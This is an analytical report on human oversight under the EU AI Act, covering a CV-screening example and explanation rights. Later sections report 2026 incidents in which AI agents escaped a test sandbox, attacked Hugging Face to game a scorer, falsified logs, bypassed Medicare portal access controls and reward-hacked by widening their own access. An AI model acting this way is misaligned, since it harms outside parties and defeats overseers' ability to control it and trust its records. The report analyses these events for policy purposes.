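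The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An exception has practical uses, since a border guard on a night shift may have no colleague nearby. But a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, while the fan only misses a football game. The police can use the exception even though the London officers Green cites trusted the computer's matches far too much.

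Some protection remains under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Police who use such a system to search recorded images for a suspect generally need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, from a judge or an administrative body whose binding decisions courts can review. They also may not make a decision that harms someone legally based solely on the system's output. The word "solely" again leaves it uncertain how much an officer has to do.

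### What the employer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

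The example of a supermarket chain that buys a program to screen CVs shows how these duties fit together. The chain receives 400 applications for 20 jobs. The program scores each applicant and puts the lowest 300 in a folder called "not recommended". Omar, one of the 300, took two years off work to care for his father. The program scored him low because the chain's past recruits rarely had career gaps.

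The provider should have noticed this before selling the program. It has to look for bias in the data, explain the program's known limits in the instructions, and give recruiters a way to see and reverse a low score. These duties apply even if the provider is based outside the EU, as the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The chain has to choose an overseer, train her and let her override the program's output. It must tell applicants that it is using the program to help choose between them. If it also uses the program for internal promotions, it must first inform the affected workers and their representatives. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

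The recruiter, Sara, has to read the applications and use her judgement, but the Act puts no duty on her personally. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) objected that the draft law put little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. It makes sense to leave the duty with the employer, because Sara does not choose the software or her own workload. If she could be fined for overlooking Omar, the chain could also blame her more easily.

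### How responsibility can fall between them

Suppose the provider's instructions require recruiters to review low-scoring applications before rejecting them. The chain gives Sara two hours for all 400 applications, or 18 seconds each. She skims the top 100 and rejects the other 300 in bulk.

When Omar complains, the provider, the chain and Sara can all defend themselves truthfully, and he still has no interview. The provider can point out that its program let Sara open every file. The chain can say that it appointed a trained recruiter with full authority to overrule the program. Sara can say that nobody could have read 400 applications in two hours.

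The chain is most at fault. It owes Sara "necessary support", which should include enough time, but the Act doesn't define the phrase and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. In an article on what smaller companies are likely to miss, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams offer only an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. The program's logs would be better evidence, but only if the provider designed it to record which files Sara opens. If the logs show that she opened four of the 300 low-scoring files, an inspector has good reason to doubt that she was overseeing anything.

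The division also becomes unclear when a deployer changes the system. Suppose the chain's technicians add a rule that subtracts ten points for any career gap longer than a year. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The chain might say it only changed a setting, while the original provider might say the system is no longer its product. Ferrario describes a similar problem in his hospital example, where the hospital's engineers alter the triage system outside the provider's direct oversight. Unless the provider had described in advance which changes customers could make, an authority would have to decide after the damage was done who was responsible.

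In *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how to enforce the duty. She says that some companies have dismissed experienced staff, then rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. She also cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. If an overseer did the same, one AI system would be checking another without human oversight.

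McClune is right that the deployer chooses the overseer, but she overstates the problem of enforcement. National authorities will be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking these duties, with lower limits for smaller firms. The difficulty is proving that an overseer with the right job title had no real chance to oversee.

Banks thinks Article 14 focuses too much on the relationship between a system and its designated human. She points to a long tradition of asking developers to study the places where people will use their products. This would help Sara, because a developer who sat beside her for one morning would notice the 18 seconds. The Act requires the provider to give the chain instructions and the chain to report problems back, but it doesn't require a developer to visit.

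### Omar's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers every use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person does not have to prove discrimination before asking.

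Article 86 improves on the GDPR because it applies to decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output and doesn't require them to be based "solely" on it. Omar therefore keeps his right even though Sara was involved. A useful answer would be that the program put him in the bottom 300 mainly because of his two-year gap, and that nobody opened his application. He could then explain the gap or show the answer to a lawyer.

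But Article 86 does not entitle Omar to have the decision reviewed or changed. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. "You did not meet our criteria" would not do that. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the right will have limited effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR's equivalent. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If Sara's review was purely symbolic, Omar might have to rely on the GDPR instead, and he may not know enough about her work to tell which law applies.

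The law's wording also leaves some doubt about when the right begins. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so the supermarket chain could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Omar could reply that Annex III already lists recruitment.

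### Does oversight have to work, or only be possible?

Article 14 mostly describes what people must be able to do. They must be people who "can" oversee the system, and the overseer must be "enabled" to understand, disregard and stop it. On a narrow reading, the provider of the CV program has done enough if Sara could have found Omar's application and moved it up the list, even though she never did and hardly any recruiter does.

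The wording also supports a more demanding reading, in which oversight must produce a good result. People must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks. The EDPS's definition of effective oversight also requires a good result. If recruiters never find the program's mistakes, their oversight has probably not minimised any risk.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, but another part of the Act can require evidence of results. Article 9 obliges providers to test a system and manage its risks until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable. Suppose the CV program wrongly rejects 60 of every 1,000 suitable applicants. Its provider considers 30 wrongful rejections acceptable and claims that recruiters will reverse the other 30. If a trial shows that recruiters reverse only six, 54 suitable applicants are still rejected,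 which exceeds the provider's own limit. A provider that relies on human oversight to make a product acceptable should therefore have to show that the oversight works.

This argument has a gap, because a provider that considers 60 wrong rejections acceptable does not need Sara to correct any of them. It can therefore give her the controls without testing whether she uses them well.

Even a careful trial would not settle how oversight works in practice, because recruiters in a trial might have five minutes for each application, while Sara has 18 seconds. Only the chain can find out what happens in its own office, but Article 26 requires it to monitor the system, not the person overseeing it. As with Anna's benefit claims, the chain could add a few test applications that describe clearly suitable people but have low scores, and see how many Sara finds.

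Article 14 therefore requires more than a nominal overseer, but it does not require proof that the overseer improves results. People in experiments often made an accurate system's results worse, so a duty to test overseers would have been a valuable addition.

### Is "trustworthy" just another word for "acceptably risky"?

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticise the Act's basic approach in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024). They argue that the EU wrongly treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. In their view, the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and is overselling what its law can achieve.

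Laux and his colleagues warn that, under the Act, people's trust in AI could fail to match its trustworthiness. In its text of Article 1, the European Commission promises trustworthy AI, but the Act's duties depend on the level of risk. A provider may sell its product once it has reduced the risks and judged that the remaining ones are acceptable. Research on trust in public institutions suggests that people care about much more than risk, including who is using a system and why. Families who remember the Dutch scandal might distrust an accurate benefits system even if it met every requirement. Other people might trust a bad system because it has an official mark.

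The obvious reply is that product-safety law has always worked like this. No lift can be free of risk, so EU law accepts a product as safe when its remaining risks are minimal and compatible with its use. Manufacturers often assess their own products, and people use lifts without asking who decided that the risk was acceptable. If the law demanded perfect AI, hospitals would have to give up software that finds cancers their doctors miss.

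This is a good defence of the method. Some risk will always remain, and a law that forces a company to find and reduce it is better than a slogan. Ferrario's account of trustworthiness also supports the method, because a provider that documents and keeps its commitments on accuracy and fairness gives people some reason to rely on its system.

The comparison with lifts is weaker when the risk is to someone's rights. People who ride in a lift share the danger but also get most of the benefit. The supermarket chain saves money on recruiters, while Omar bears the risk of being wrongly rejected and had no say in whether that risk was acceptable. Engineers can also agree more easily on how often a cable may fail than on how many carers an employer may wrongly turn away. Laux and his colleagues are therefore right about the word "trustworthy". The Act could honestly promise AI whose known risks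 a company has reduced and documented, which is worth having but is less than the word suggests.

### Why the EU postponed the duty

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, a delay of 16 months for the CV program and 12 months for a medical device. Leaseurope (2026), an association of leasing companies, notes that the new dates are fixed. The Commission had proposed linking them to the availability of standards and other support.

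The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons. Technical standards and official guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The Parliament and Council argued that without these, companies would face much higher costs and member states might apply the same duty differently. The argument is a serious one in the case of a small provider that cannot afford to redesign its product after an authority interprets "effectively overseen" in an unexpected way.

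The delay is harder to justify for the simplest parts of the duty. A supermarket chain does not need a technical standard to give Sara more time or let her overrule a score. The EU could have kept the original date for those obligations and postponed only those that depend on detailed testing methods. The Omnibus is presented as making compliance easier without reducing protection, but the duty protects nobody until it applies. Omar can still rely on the GDPR and discrimination law, though neither requires the provider to design its program for oversight.

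The delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Under the Omnibus, one unit sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A provider could therefore sell its first copy of a CV program in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years. If a better screen for overseers counted as a significant change, the exemption would give the provider a reason not to add it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

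Other changes affect oversight less directly. Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, such as industrial robots, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the separate law on machinery by August 2028. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for other products if existing safety law protects people at least as well. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to support their learning. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need proper training once the postponed duties apply.

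### Standards and guidance on oversight

In October 2026 the EU listed the first harmonised standard under the Act, which covers quality management. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on another, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A standard can fairly easily specify how quickly a stop button must work or what a log must record, but it is much harder to write a standard that distinguishes a recruiter who is using her judgement from one who is only clicking.

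Official guidance has also been slow. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) says the Commission planned to publish guidance on a range of high-risk issues during 2026. The guidelines for deciding which systems are high-risk were due in February, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). Mayer Brown (2026) lists them as still a draft at the end of July, by which time the Commission had adopted its final guidelines on transparency.

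Those draft guidelines help a provider find out whether Article 14 applies, but not how to comply with it. The Commission must also write guidelines on the requirements themselves, including Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26, but the Omnibus sets no separate deadline for these. In the meantime, companies can start with a guide of more than 30 pages on human oversight from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, although authorities in other countries do not have to follow it.

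The extra time will be useful if the Commission and the standards bodies spend some of it studying real overseers. They could find out how many applications a recruiter can review before she stops noticing mistakes, and put the answer in the guidance. Otherwise, companies may reach December 2027 with a detailed standard for the stop button but still not knowing how much time Sara needs.

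## AI agents that acted outside their instructions in 2026

A recruiter who oversees a CV program knows it will produce a score for each applicant, but an AI agent chooses its own steps, so the person responsible for it may not know what to check. Several agents at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, went beyond their instructions in 2026, and two incidents are especially well documented. In June, an agent that was looking up health statistics got into a restricted part of an Australian government portal. In July, hundreds of agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to, and the company found out only afterwards.

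### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software and to decide what safeguards they needed. It intended each agent to work without access to the internet or the other agents. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the incident. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions allowed each agent to use only one specified weakness in its target and warned that any other method would count as a failure.

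Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be attacked through the specified weakness. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Most of the damage was done by an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, so the agents rarely gave up and instead looked for ways to cheat. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

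Some agents escaped the isolated environment, and between 11 and 13 July they used exposed login details and software flaws to enter parts of Hugging Face's systems. METR counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 that took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

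OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, they were trying to pass a test, and neither report suggests that they set out to harm Hugging Face.

METR later read the agents' written reasoning and found that they often described the attack as outside their task, and even as unethical, but joined in because it would help the group. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which reported at the end of July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what goes on inside a model. Still, these agents had a clear instruction and found ways around it, so clearer wording would probably not have prevented the attack.

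### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had alarms, people on call and the power to stop the test at any time. Its staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and internet access that the company had not allowed | Nothing that the company's report mentions |
| 27 June | An alarm, which they traced to agents in an ExploitGym test that were communicating and probing the network | Advised that the test could continue |
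| 5 July | Another alarm, and evidence that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service | Took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test and, the next day, connected its agents to the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on earlier signals. The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend because the staff on call had traced the alarm to the right test and could have stopped it. They may have expected a hacking test to set off security alarms, which would make the decision easier to understand. But that expectation would also make alarms easiest to dismiss during the test most likely to go wrong.

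Staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or see why it mattered. OpenAI therefore fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests with agents that had already learned to communicate in this way. The agents found a new route within about a day.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July, a week after the attack had ended.

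OpenAI could still control the agents once it understood what had happened. It stopped the ExploitGym tests, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model. In the terms of the EU's 2019 guidelines, people were on the loop and in command throughout, but they did not realise soon enough that they needed to intervene.

Investigators also need reliable records, but some agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions, apparently to fool the automatic scorer rather than any person. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The discrepancy matters beyond OpenAI because the AI Act also relies on automatic logs to show what a high-risk system did.

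### The Medicare portal

The agent that entered the Australian portal was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*. OpenAI expected it to use public statistics. On 19 June it got past the access controls of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

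Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay in reporting the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff first noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

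Word of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For about 54 of those days, OpenAI had not recorded the incident. It then knew for another 29 days without telling the agency, and the government's own delay added the last nine. TechRadar also gives July as the date of discovery, which would mean OpenAI waited even longer to tell the agency.

The email's wording may not have helped. It opened by reporting a vulnerability in the portal, as an outside researcher might, and then explained that an OpenAI model had used it. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It also admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

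OpenAI said that, besides the Medicare incident, its agents had accessed a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales, retrieved configuration details and survey statistics from a health reporting system in Victoria, and queried an Australian fire-history service for information it was not meant to reveal. None of these agents was taking a hacking test at the time, and the one that queried the fire-history service was researching wildfire statistics.

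Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar behaviour by their own systems. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. How much the public hears still depends largely on the company. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI discussed another case, which it called the "wiki incident", only after Reuters had reported it. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend.

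### Why people cannot approve every action

The obvious remedy, making an agent ask before every action, soon becomes impractical. It would put a human in the loop at each step, as when a radiologist reads every scan.

The Hugging Face agents sent their 70,000 messages and files in about five days. A supervisor spending 30 seconds on each would have needed 583 hours, so keeping up would have taken about five people reading day and night. This estimate leaves out everything else the agents did. It also covers only 1,200 agents, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands.

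Long tasks also produce more text than people can realistically read. METR obtained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Even if each had been only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. METR's small team had six days on site, so it gave most of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In one case, an agent under review had given a malicious change an innocent-looking description, and the AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

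Even in an ordinary office, requiring a person to approve every action undermines oversight. Suppose Priya, an accountant, asks an agent to sort out a year of supplier invoices. It needs to open 2,000 files, send 60 emails and change 40 sets of bank details. If she spends ten seconds approving each action, she will need nearly six hours. Only the changes to bank details could send money to a fraudster, but she will probably have stopped reading the requests by the time those appear.

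A second AI model can also monitor the first and alert a person when something looks wrong. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which another model reviews actions that need special permission and either blocks risky ones or refers them to the user. IT Brief New Zealand describes a similar arrangement for a long-running OpenAI model, in which a monitor can pause a session and the user decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed some past cases of misbehaviour, the new controls caught far more of them, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

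This division of labour might also help Anna, the benefits reviewer, but in both cases a person sees only what the monitor flags, so somebody has to keep measuring what it misses. Replaying known failures is a good start, but it gives little evidence of whether the monitor would catch tricks that no agent has tried yet.

### Singapore's limits in advance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 as voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. The framework advises them to decide first whether a task suits an agent, then limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy. It also advises them to require human approval at chosen checkpoints, above all before high-stakes or irreversible actions, rather than for every action. It warns about automation bias, which can lead people at these checkpoints to pay too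 little attention.

Priya's firm might let the agent read invoices freely and draft emails but not send them. It could block the agent from the payment system and require her approval for any change to bank details. She would then have 40 decisions to make instead of 2,100, and could call a supplier whose new account looked odd. Most of the protection comes from choices the firm made without time pressure before the agent started.

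Setting limits in advance is probably the best available approach for everyday agents, but the incidents of 2026 expose two weaknesses. First, limits work only if the agent cannot get past them. OpenAI cut its test agents off from the internet, and they found a way out. Second, Singapore's framework calls for technical controls and testing as well as written rules, but a small firm can hardly test an agent as thoroughly as the company that built it.

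The other weakness is that someone has to identify the critical steps beforehand. A list of irreversible actions would include payments and deletions, but the Medicare agent mostly read things. A checkpoint designed for payments would not have stopped it, even though getting past a government's access controls plainly needed permission. A better limit would have been a list of approved sources, with an instruction to stop and report when those sources did not contain the answer. That would make the agent less useful, and many customers would be tempted to switch the limit off.

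### Loss of control in the EU's rules

The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act depends on a system's purpose, so it would not normally cover an agent that looks up statistics. But the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, which companies use to build agents, and these have applied since August 2025.

The strictest of them cover models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

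The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes self-improvement among the possible causes. The EU's experts had explained the worry about self-improvement in their 2018 draft but then cut it.

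Because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, a signatory must work out how it could happen, decide beforehand how much risk it will accept, and test the model against that level. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it before going ahead. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, and a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

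OpenAI's 29 days of silence about the Medicare breach would look very bad under such a deadline if the breach counted as serious, which is debatable because the agent apparently saw no personal data. Under the Code, the report would go to the regulator, so Services Australia would not necessarily have learned of the breach any sooner.

The bigger gap is that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, was already on sale. OpenAI never intended to release the model that ran the other 95 per cent, so it could argue that the Act did not apply to that model. The exclusion is meant to protect laboratory work that affects nobody outside the laboratory, but in July this work reached another company's servers.

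The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models only on 2 August 2026, after both incidents. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

### Pauses, a voluntary accord and proposed laws

Companies could react faster than any legislature. Besides shutting down the research model, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses delayed the companies' work, but each company decided what to pause and when it was safe to resume. The August repairs were evidently not enough, because in September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models.

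On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Such a committee might have helped in June and July, when news of the message board did not reach the people who needed it. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

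How much an outside auditor achieves depends on the terms of access. OpenAI did not pay METR for its review, but gave it about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI also provided more than a thousand transcripts and invited METR back twice when it needed more data. But OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions in advance, and the review's scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation worked. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any removals that were important to its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access could have asked why the test continued after 27 June.

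On 14 September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. It was concerned with risks to human rights from AI in general, so its proposal could help a person refused a benefit by an algorithm as well as a company attacked by AI agents. The committee can only recommend a bill, and the government decides whether to introduce one.

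Australia has gone further towards legislation. On 10 November its government announced a regulator for the most advanced AI, with power to impose significant penalties. According to a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal would require companies to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changes in the standards. There is no draft bill yet, nor any threshold for which models the law would cover. Information Age expects legislation in 2027.

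The duty to report incidents rapidly addresses the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and the agency did not. It would not help with the preceding 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. The duty to maintain security controls matters more for that period, and its value will depend on whether the regulator requires monitoring that works during training and tests.

Australia is also considering a crime of "failure to prevent". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that a company could commit it by developing a model that does harm and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended a break-in. Courts would still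 have to decide which steps were reasonable, and a company that ignored its own alarms would have difficulty showing that it had taken them.

### A control problem or a bad test?

Some people see the incidents as evidence that developers do not know how to keep capable agents within limits. OpenAI's findings give this view some support. During training, a model receives a reward when its attempt scores as a success, which makes similar attempts more likely. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the page had no setting for it. The agent gave itself wider access to the machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

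The company had thus been unknowingly rewarding the behaviour it wanted to prevent. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. This matters for regulation because stronger security barriers would not change how the agents had learned to respond to them.

Others blame unusual test conditions. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It had removed safeguards to measure what the models could do. When it later repeated such tests with the instructions and software that customers get, attempts to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case it tested. The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards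 of a public model.

This is good evidence that customers face a lower risk than the headlines suggest, but it comes from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments on a failure the company had already studied closely. It also offers little reassurance to Hugging Face, because companies will keep testing models without safeguards, since they cannot otherwise measure what the models are capable of. During those tests, people outside the laboratory depend entirely on the test's isolation, which failed in July.

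The incidents indicate that persistent agents sometimes break limits when a task is blocked, and that their developers can take weeks to notice. OpenAI shut down its research model, and neither report describes an agent that prevented a shutdown, so the incidents do not show that developers can no longer stop their agents.

### Distraction, and the case against new rules

Another objection is that rogue agents distract governments from the automated decisions that already affect millions of people. Albanese described the direct implications of the Medicare incident as minor, whereas Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, hurt hundreds of thousands of people. Voters and ministers find a break-in by an AI agent more alarming than a spreadsheet error, regardless of which does more harm.

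IBTimes UK's *Australian Government Agencies Shared Citizens' Bank, Welfare, and Tax Data* describes a task force that Services Australia helps to lead against benefit fraud. In 2024, the agencies involved agreed to plan for an ethics and human oversight framework with a risk register. Correspondence from September 2025 indicates that they found the framework too difficult to implement, and an ethics guide replaced it in October. Gabrielle Josling, an independent researcher, told the national auditor that the change removed the requirements for defined assessments and reviews.

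The article does not show that anyone has been wrongly accused, or that worry about agents caused the change. But it would be odd for the government to demand strict oversight from OpenAI while its own agencies dropped an oversight plan because it was hard. The objection also overstates how much the two problems compete, because finding out what an agent did to a portal takes many of the same skills as checking why a fraud model selected a family.

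One practical argument against new regulation is that companies may investigate less and write less down if each disclosure leads to fines or prosecution. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from a company that let outsiders read its records. METR says it worried while drafting its report that the experience might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

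That is a reason to write the rules carefully, but a weak reason to have no rules. OpenAI had no duty to report, and it waited 29 days to tell Services Australia. A law could punish companies that hide incidents and protect those that report them promptly. The Australian review recommended exploring such protections, including for near misses. Piper Alderman points out that the government's announcement does not limit how authorities may use what companies tell them.
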